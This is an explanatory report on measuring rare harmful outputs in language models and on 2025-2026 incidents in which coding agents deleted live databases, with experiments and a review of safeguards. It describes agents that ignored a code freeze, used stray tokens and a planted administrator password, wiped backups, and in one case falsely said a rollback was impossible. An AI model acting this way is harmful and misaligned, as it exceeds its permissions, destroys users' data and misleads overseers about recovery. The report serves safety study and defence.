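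Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) argue in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that if one crash by a self-driving car outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of safe driving, the maker must test the car for at least 100 million miles to be reasonably confident that it is worth deploying.

A failure rate that takes months to verify may still be too high. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. If one message in a million received a harmful answer, there would be over 2,500 harmful answers a day.

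### Estimating rare failures with fewer runs

Researchers can use fewer runs by testing where failures are likely and then correcting the results for that selection. Uesato and colleagues did this with a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand. The finished program fell about once in 110,000 attempts, but earlier versions had fallen much more often. The team trained a predictor on the earlier falls, used it to choose dangerous starting positions, and typically found a fall within 33 attempts. This method works only if the finished program fails in ways related to how its earlier versions failed.

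Angell and colleagues apply a similar idea to language models. They compare a model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples to get a fixed pattern, then add that pattern to the model's activity to make an unsafe copy. They use importance sampling, drawing answers from the copy and weighting each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy.

For example, suppose the original gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 draws and the copy once in ten, with every harmful answer 1,000 times likelier in the copy. In 500 draws, the copy produces about 50 harmful answers. Each is given a weight of one thousandth, for a total of 0.05, so the estimated rate for the original is 0.05 / 500, or one in 10,000. Drawing 500 answers from the original instead would have a 95% chance of producing no harmful ones. In tests, the method matched plain sampling with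 10 to 20 times fewer draws.

Importance sampling can fail without warning in the results. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that the copy may rarely produce some of the harmful answers that the original gives. If half of the original's harmful answers are of a type the copy almost never produces, most estimates will be about half the true rate. Occasionally the copy does produce such an answer, and its enormous weight makes the estimate far too high.

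Liu, Didier and colleagues start many answers with the original model instead of the copy, and pause at intervals to sort the unfinished ones by how likely they seem to turn harmful. They then continue more copies of the likeliest answers and fewer of the rest, adjusting the weights so that each group's total stays the same. If 10 of 1,000 unfinished answers look dangerous, those 10 together carry 1% of the total weight. The researchers might continue 500 copies of them, each with a weight of 0.002%. At the end, they add up the weights of the harmful answers.

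The estimate is right on average however badly the sorting works, but bad sorting makes it noisier. On one story prompt where about 1 answer in 80,000 was toxic, the best version needed about half as many samples as plain sampling, while sorting by how toxic the text already looked needed more than twice as many, because it is hard to predict a story's ending from its first words.

They also tested the April method from Angell and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples per estimate. Its estimates were off by an average of 31% for disinformation (against 14% for their own method), 44% for hate and harassment (against 16%) and 129% for illegal goods (against 26%). Each comparison rests on five repeats. The reference value for illegal goods is also uncertain, because 10,000 plain samples would contain only about 25 harmful answers. For disinformation, where about one answer in 39 was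 harmful, 1,024 plain samples would typically be off by about 20%, so neither method was needed.

These estimates each apply to a specific prompt, but a deployed model receives prompts nobody has tested. Angell and colleagues used their estimates for 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. However, a random split probably puts versions of the same request in both groups, which makes prediction easier than it would be for new requests.

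These methods have been tested on language models' written replies, but not on agents that act. Angell and colleagues outline an extension to longer conversations that adds a simulated user. An agent would also need a simulated computer, because whether a command does harm depends on what the computer stores. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes its related sorting and copying technique as diagnostic rather than defensive. An operator who learns that an agent will do serious damage once in 10,000 runs still has to limit what the agent can reach.

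## Software agents that took live data for disposable data, 2025 and 2026

In three incidents between July 2025 and July 2026, a coding agent (a language model that runs commands for a programmer) deleted a live database during routine work. Programmers usually keep the live, or production, database, which serves real users, separate from test databases, which they can wipe and rebuild. A command that is routine on a test database can do serious damage if run on the live one.

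Each incident is known only from the accounts of one or two parties, and nobody counted the similar jobs that agents finished without harm, so the incidents can't show how often agents fail this way. Retellings are also unreliable. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) compared 253 records of agent incidents with the most detailed sources they could find. They corrected 76 records and found two that the sources contradicted. One of the two was a report that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, which the broadcaster investigated and attributed to human error.

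### Replit's agent, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app on the programming platform Replit. He had declared a code freeze and told Replit's agent many times to change nothing without permission. The agent still deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

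Replit's chief executive confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted live data. Wang and colleagues trace the loss to a database shared by development and the live site. The agent may therefore have treated the database as a development one, but the exact command is less clear than in the other two incidents. SFist (2025) reports that when Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had "panicked". This reply is poor evidence of the cause, because language models can produce plausible explanations that are false.

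The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. Replit's rollback then restored the data, according to *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026). The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described rollback as covering database changes. Lemkin seems to have believed the agent at first, so its false claim could have made a recoverable loss permanent.

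Wang and colleagues rebuilt the incident offline. Their agent has to repair a search function during a code freeze. According to the project's notes, the tests and the live site use the same database. Running the tests, a normal way to check a repair, recreates a table and wipes 1,206 live records. Current models wiped the records this way in about half of the runs. When the tests used a temporary database, the records survived in all 15 runs.

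Models varied widely around the average. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna never wiped the records in 60 further runs. The rebuild shows that a shared database is enough to cause such a loss, but it does not show that Lemkin's agent ran the same command.

### The Cursor agent at PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car rental companies. Its founder, Jer Crane, reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had deleted the company's live database and volume-level backups in nine seconds.

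The agent was working in staging, a test copy of the live system, when a credential didn't match. According to a summary of Crane's account on bubbles.town, the agent set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a block of storage at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Someone had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete live volumes. The agent called Railway's `volumeDelete` function, which required no confirmation. Railway stored the volume's backups on the volume itself, so the deletion erased them too.

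Deleting a volume makes sense as a repair only if its data is disposable, so the agent seems to have mistaken the live volume for a staging one. The Verge cautions, however, that some of the details come from the chatbot's own report. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* describes how PocketOS began rebuilding its data by hand. Railway later recovered the data from its own backups and changed its interface to delay deletions.

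Retellings disagree about how the agent got access. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes that it found a key for Amazon's cloud service, while the Freedom of the Press Foundation writes that the developer gave it access to the live system. In Crane's version, PocketOS didn't know what the token could do. The difference matters for prevention because a developer can decide not to grant access, but would first have to find a token with unknown powers.

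### Claude Opus 5 and the shadow database, July 2026

The third incident involved Prisma, a tool that manages changes to a database's structure. It stores each change as a file of commands called a migration. Madden (2026), writing for Prisma in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, explains that older versions needed a second, disposable database to plan a migration. At the start of every run, Prisma wiped this "shadow database" without asking for confirmation, then replayed all earlier migrations in it to work out what structure the real database should have.

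Prisma usually created the shadow database itself. Many hosting companies don't allow that, so their customers had to supply an address. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, a Russian news report based on the developer's Reddit post, gives the sequence:

1. The developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website, hosted by Supabase, and let it run commands and repair the database's structure.
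2. The agent wrote temporary scripts and ran several Prisma commands.
3. It ran `prisma migrate diff` and gave the live database's address as the shadow database.
4. Prisma wiped the database at that address, which reset all 22 tables.
5. Prisma started rebuilding the tables from an outdated set of migrations. Two tables, for blog posts and access keys, were missing from that set and disappeared completely.
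6. Minutes later, the agent reported that it had destroyed the database and was to blame.

The site lost nearly 130 entries about software tools, the settings for 21 comparison pages, and its records of users, reviews and likes. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other surviving copies, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026).

The command was destructive only because of the database address it was given. On a test copy it would have been harmless, because Prisma needs only an empty space in the shadow database to build tables. With an empty test database, step 4 would have removed nothing, step 5 would have created some empty tables, and Prisma would have printed its comparison. With a copy of the live data, step 4 would have destroyed the copy and left the original intact.

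The agent may have mistaken the live database for a disposable one, or it may have known that the database was live but not that Prisma would wipe it. Labelling the address "production" would help with the first mistake but not necessarily with the second. The command's name doesn't help with the second, since `diff` suggests a comparison that changes nothing.

People can make the same mistake. A user on Answer Overflow reported losing a database of about 800,000 records after Prisma asked for a shadow database and the user changed the connection address. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* describes an agent that picked up the live address from a settings file without looking for it. Wisp concluded that the same command would have done no damage to a local database.

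Madden blames such losses on the tool, not the agent. Prisma 8 plans migrations without connecting to any database, so there is no shadow database to confuse with the live one. That design prevents this particular loss even if the agent gets the address wrong. Prisma has a product to promote, but the argument also counts against its own earlier versions.

### Do agents check before they delete?

Three experiments from 2026 come close to measuring how often agents check which environment they are in.

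Kaya and colleagues gave four small open models tasks on databases that held both staging and live data. In one of these systems, Valkey, every connection starts in database 0, which held the live data. The instructions told the agents that the staging data was in database 1. In two tasks to clean up or reset staging, the agents destroyed original live records in 42 of 72 runs.

In 38 runs, the agent issued a wipe command without first switching to database 1. In 23 of them, the command emptied only the current database, so switching first would have made it correct. The other 15 used a command that empties every database. The risk for commercial agents is lower than in these tests, because the models tested were small and the layout made the mistake easy to make.

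Wang and colleagues used another model to read 164 harmful runs by two stronger models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, covering several kinds of incident. The agents never named the hazard in their text before acting, although in 64 runs they had already received output that revealed it. The sample excludes runs in which an agent noticed the danger and stopped, so these figures don't measure how often agents fail to check across all runs.

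*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode on 69 maintenance tasks, each worded in 32 ways. When the agents acted, they changed the wrong object or did more than the task required in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, depending on the agent and model. Vague references such as "the old one" caused most of the wrong-object errors. Wording that placed the task on a shared or live system barely made the agents less likely to act. Most of the instructions were deliberately vague, so these percentages don't apply to everyday work.

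Few of the harmful actions appear to be rare results of random sampling. Wang and colleagues went back to the first harmful step in each of 208 runs and had the same model choose again five times. Only 14 cases met their definition of a rare slip. Less randomness at that step would therefore have prevented few of these losses, though earlier random choices may have led the agent there.

A check can also wrongly suggest that data is safe to delete. In one recreated incident, an agent copies a user's documents and then deletes the originals, but the files are empty placeholders for documents stored online. The placeholders passed the user's own check, so Codex and Claude Code accepted the worthless copies and lost the files in all six runs.

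### Why a rule was weaker than a warning

Lemkin's code freeze was an instruction, and nothing in the software enforced it. Wang and colleagues tested how much such text helps. They took incidents that each model had repeated in at least two of three runs and changed one thing at a time:

| Change | Harmful runs, across five models |
|---|---|
| None | 85% to 98% |
| Unrelated note after each tool output | 83% to 98% |
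| User repeats the rule | 67% to 80% |
| Note states the hazard | 58% to 82% |
| Note states the hazard and its consequence | 2.5% to 62% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest figure, with one harmful run in 40. In the Replit rebuild, a note that the tests would drop the live database was effective. Repeating the rule was much less effective, perhaps because an agent that thinks it is only running tests has no reason to apply a rule about changing live data.

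Someone has to know the hazard in advance to write a warning like this, and the warning does not always work. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took the harmful step again in 22 of its 49 harmful runs, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 15 of 49, even with a warning directly before the step.

### Which safeguards were missing

| Safeguard | Replit | PocketOS | Personal site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate test database | Missing; development shared the live one | Staging existed, but the token worked on live data | Not used for this command |
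| Restricted access | Missing | Missing; a token for domains could delete volumes | Missing; the developer granted broad access |
| Confirmation before destructive commands | Only as an instruction | Missing | Missing |
| Backups out of the agent's reach | Replit's rollback | Railway's own backups | Some surviving backups and other copies |

The backups in the last row limited the loss in every case. They made it possible to recover from the wrong action but did not prevent it.

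**Separate test databases** would have prevented the July loss if the agent had used one as the shadow database. They also prevented every loss in the Replit rebuild. Replit's fixes after the incident included separating databases, according to Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*. At PocketOS, separation failed because the agent could reach a token that worked in both environments. A test environment therefore also needs credentials that don't work on the live system.

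Read-only access would have stopped Prisma from wiping the live database, but it would also have stopped the agent from repairing it. The developer would have needed a test database for the repair and a separate way to apply the result.

Kaya and colleagues tested a weaker restriction, which let agents edit individual records but generally not delete whole tables or databases. On Valkey, it reduced the share of runs that destroyed original records from 11% to zero. On the PostgreSQL database, the share stayed at 4.9%. Many of those losses came from ordinary record deletions, which the restriction allowed. When a task called for freeing disk space and the system blocked agents from emptying or dropping a table, they sometimes deleted its records instead.

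A restricted account also gives little protection if the agent can find credentials for a more privileged one. Kaya and colleagues planted an administrator's password in a table, and one model, Qwen3.5-9B, used the password in 20 of the 70 runs in which it saw it. The PocketOS agent similarly used a token it had found.

**Confirmation before destructive commands** prevented harm in all 135 of Wang and colleagues' test runs, but their simulated user approved only actions that the task had asked for. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, but someone used to approving requests may easily miss a dangerous one.

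The software also has to identify which actions need a user's approval. The 2026 paper *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* reports that Codex requires approval for actions marked as destructive and that Claude Code excludes some critical deletions from automatic approval. Prisma's *ORM 6.15.0, AI Safety Guardrails for Destructive Commands & More* describes a guard that makes agents get explicit permission before running `prisma migrate reset`. The July agent wiped the database with a different command, `prisma migrate diff`. A useful request for confirmation would have named the database and stated that Prisma was about to erase it.

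Backups can undo mistakes that the other safeguards miss. Kaya and colleagues ran scripted mistakes on four database systems. Without backups, 68 of the mistakes caused permanent loss of protected records, and with the vendors' minimum backup setup, none did. These backups were unusually complete because nobody had added legitimate data since they were made, whereas a company that backs up once a night could still lose a day's work.

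Backups stored next to the data are much less safe. In Kaya and colleagues' tests, agents with the default permissions caused permanent loss in 392 runs, and in 215 of these they destroyed only a backup copy. In most of the 215, the user had told the agent to remove everything not on a list, and the list left out the backup. In 61 of the 215, the agent deleted the backup to free disk space. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that no account available to an agent be able to delete both the data and its backups.

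Delaying deletion gives people time to notice a mistake without asking them to approve every command. By default, ClickHouse, another database system, lets users restore a table for eight minutes after it is dropped. Apache Cassandra saves a copy before it empties or drops a table, and those copies undid the loss in all 62 runs where agents destroyed protected records under its default permissions. The July agent reported the damage within minutes, so even a short delay might have saved the site's data.
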